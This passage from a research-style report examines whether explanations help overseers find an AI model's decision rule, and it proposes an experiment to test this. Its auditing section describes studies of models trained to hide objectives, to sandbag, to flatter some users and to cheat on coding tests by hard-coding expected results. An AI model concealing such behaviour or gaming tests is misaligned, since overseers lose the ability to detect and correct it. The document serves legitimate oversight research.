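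- the score that an ideal reader could reach from people's unaided decisions alone.

The benchmark minus the baseline is the most any explanation could add. The benchmark minus the score from unaided decisions is the most people could still gain. After the experiment, the researchers compare these limits with the actual gain, which is people's average score with the explanation minus their average score without it.

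For an overseer of the urn game who already believes "C", the calculation gives different answers for different sets of test cases:

| Test cases | Baseline | Score with "C" | Room left for an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 54.6% | 94.6% | 5.4 points |
| Each combination once | 62.5% | 87.5% | 12.5 points |
| C white in every case, A and D both coloured in half | 50% | 50% | 50 points |

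Even a perfect explanation could add only 5.4 points on random draws, so an experimenter who tested this overseer on them could easily conclude that explanations are useless.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments in which people had help from an AI. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised their accuracy by 10 points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, so people may have gotten much of the benefit regardless of which words were highlighted. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, explanations made almost no difference. The method would have predicted this, since most of the explanations contained little useful information that people hadn't already used.

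The paper also proves that an ideal agent gains nothing from an explanation if it already sees all the features. The result doesn't apply to someone still looking for the rule, because the proof assumes the agent knows how the features relate to the right answer. The urn game's explanations depended on the true rule, so they contained information players lacked.

In another demonstration, the language model Qwen3-14B acted as a simulated auditor and had to judge whether another model's training data had included toxic comments. The auditor received between one and five of the most important features in the other model's internal activity. Three features contained nearly all the information an ideal reader could use, but they raised the auditor's accuracy by only 2 points. Five raised it by 4 points, still well short of the benchmark, so the auditor wasn't making full use of the information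 it had.

### Auditors searching for a trained-in behaviour

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and challenge others to find it. This tests whether auditors can state what the model does without being given a list of features. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), using a model that had learned to pursue high scores in ways its developers did not intend, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective. In *Auditing games for sandbagging* (2025), the auditors had to identify models that deliberately underperformed, and could not do so just by sending inputs and reading outputs.

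People who know the answer can't be tested again, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each and not to confess to it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any of them was right.

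| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain text continued by the model, from many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Messages written by the model as if it were the user, from many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Answers whose opening words were fixed in advance, from many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations by another auditing program | 30.9% |
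| Answers from a model whose internal activity had been pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

A helper model wrote the prompts for the top three rows. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat. The variety of the evidence seems to have mattered more than the technique.

The most useful evidence often suggested which feature the investigator should vary. One model gave only positive feedback to people from the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this in ordinary chat. When the model wrote messages in the user's role, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated users from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

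Tools that read a model's internal activity helped in some cases. One tool raised the success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 for a model biased against AI regulation. But learning of a relevant feature wasn't always enough. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The tool pointed to the format of such problems, but the investigator still asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

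None of the tools gave the investigator short causal explanations of single decisions. The investigator could ask the models for reasons in ordinary chat, but they had learned not to reveal the behaviour. The results therefore don't show whether true explanations like those in the urn game would help an auditor.

The success rate also varied with how the researchers had trained the models, averaging 51.3% across the tools for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that deliberately implanted behaviours may be easier to find than those that emerge on their own. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because an overseer who will act on a rule has to know which guess is right.

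### A study that would settle the question for AI models

A direct test would repeat the urn comparison with language models in place of urns. The cases could be loan applications with eight yes-or-no features, which have 256 combinations. The researchers would ask a model to decide each combination ten times. These 2,560 queries would reveal the rule the model follows, so the researchers could use ordinary models as well as specially trained ones.

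Specially trained models would still help cover a range of rules, but the researchers would have to check that the training had worked. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only seven of 13 AuditBench models passed such a check. To pass, a model had to show its stated behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did.

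The study should include at least a dozen rules of different shapes: a single feature, two features joined by "and", two separate routes, and a feature that blocks the outcome. In some of them, the rarer route should decide fewer than 5% of ordinary cases. The researchers would calculate the explanations from the measured rules, except in the group that gets self-explanations. Overseers, some of them people and some AI models, would be in one of seven groups:

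| Group | What the overseer sees |
|---|---|
| Observation alone | Cases and decisions |
| Selective explanations | The same, plus the highest-scoring cause of each decision |
| Unselective explanations | The same cases, plus an actual cause picked at random from the full list |
| Highlighting | The same cases, with the features from the selective explanations marked but no sentence about causes |
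| Complete explanations | The same cases, plus every actual cause |
| Self-explanations | The same cases, plus the model's own reason for each decision |
| Full observation | All 256 combinations and decisions |

Overseers outside the full-observation group would see 4, 8, 16 or 32 distinct cases. Different overseers would get different sets of cases, but the same sets would appear in every group. The researchers could then work out how many unexplained cases are as useful as one explained case.

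For the tests, the cases and explanations would go out of view. People would keep only their notes, and an AI overseer would start a new conversation with only its own. Each overseer would then do three things:

1. State the rule by listing every combination of features that leads to approval, in a fixed format that a program can run on all 256 combinations.
2. Predict 20 ordinary cases and 20 cases chosen to expose the most tempting wrong rules, with separate scores for each set.
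3. Predict the effect of 20 alterations, including changes to features that the explanations never mentioned.

The main measure should be the share of overseers who state exactly the right rule. If 20% do so with observation alone and 35% do so with selective explanations, the researchers need about 138 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study's seven groups would then need 966 people in total, if everyone with a limited sample sees eight cases. The researchers could test other sample sizes more cheaply with AI overseers, but they should use several different models, because a thousand runs of one model would show only how that model learns.

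The full-observation group would show how often overseers can state a rule when they have all the evidence. If few can, poor results in the other groups may reflect how hard the rule is to put into words, and the researchers should give more weight to the predictions.
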